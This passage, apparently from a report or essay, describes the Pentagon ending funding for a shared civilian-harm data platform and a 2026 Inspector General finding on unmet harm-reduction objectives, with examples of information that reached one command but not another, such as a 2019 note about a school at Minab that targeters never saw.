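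The Pentagon ended funding for a shared data platform on civilian harm that was due to begin operating on 1 October 2025. In May 2026 the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the department hadn't fully met any of the 11 objectives in its plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm, and might not comply with a policy that federal law requires. The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure compliance, but the under secretary for policy didn't agree that the department needed one. Without a shared platform, one command could hold a complete log of the ferry strike while the families' report sat unread at another. Similarly, the people choosing targets never saw the 2019 note about the school at Minab.
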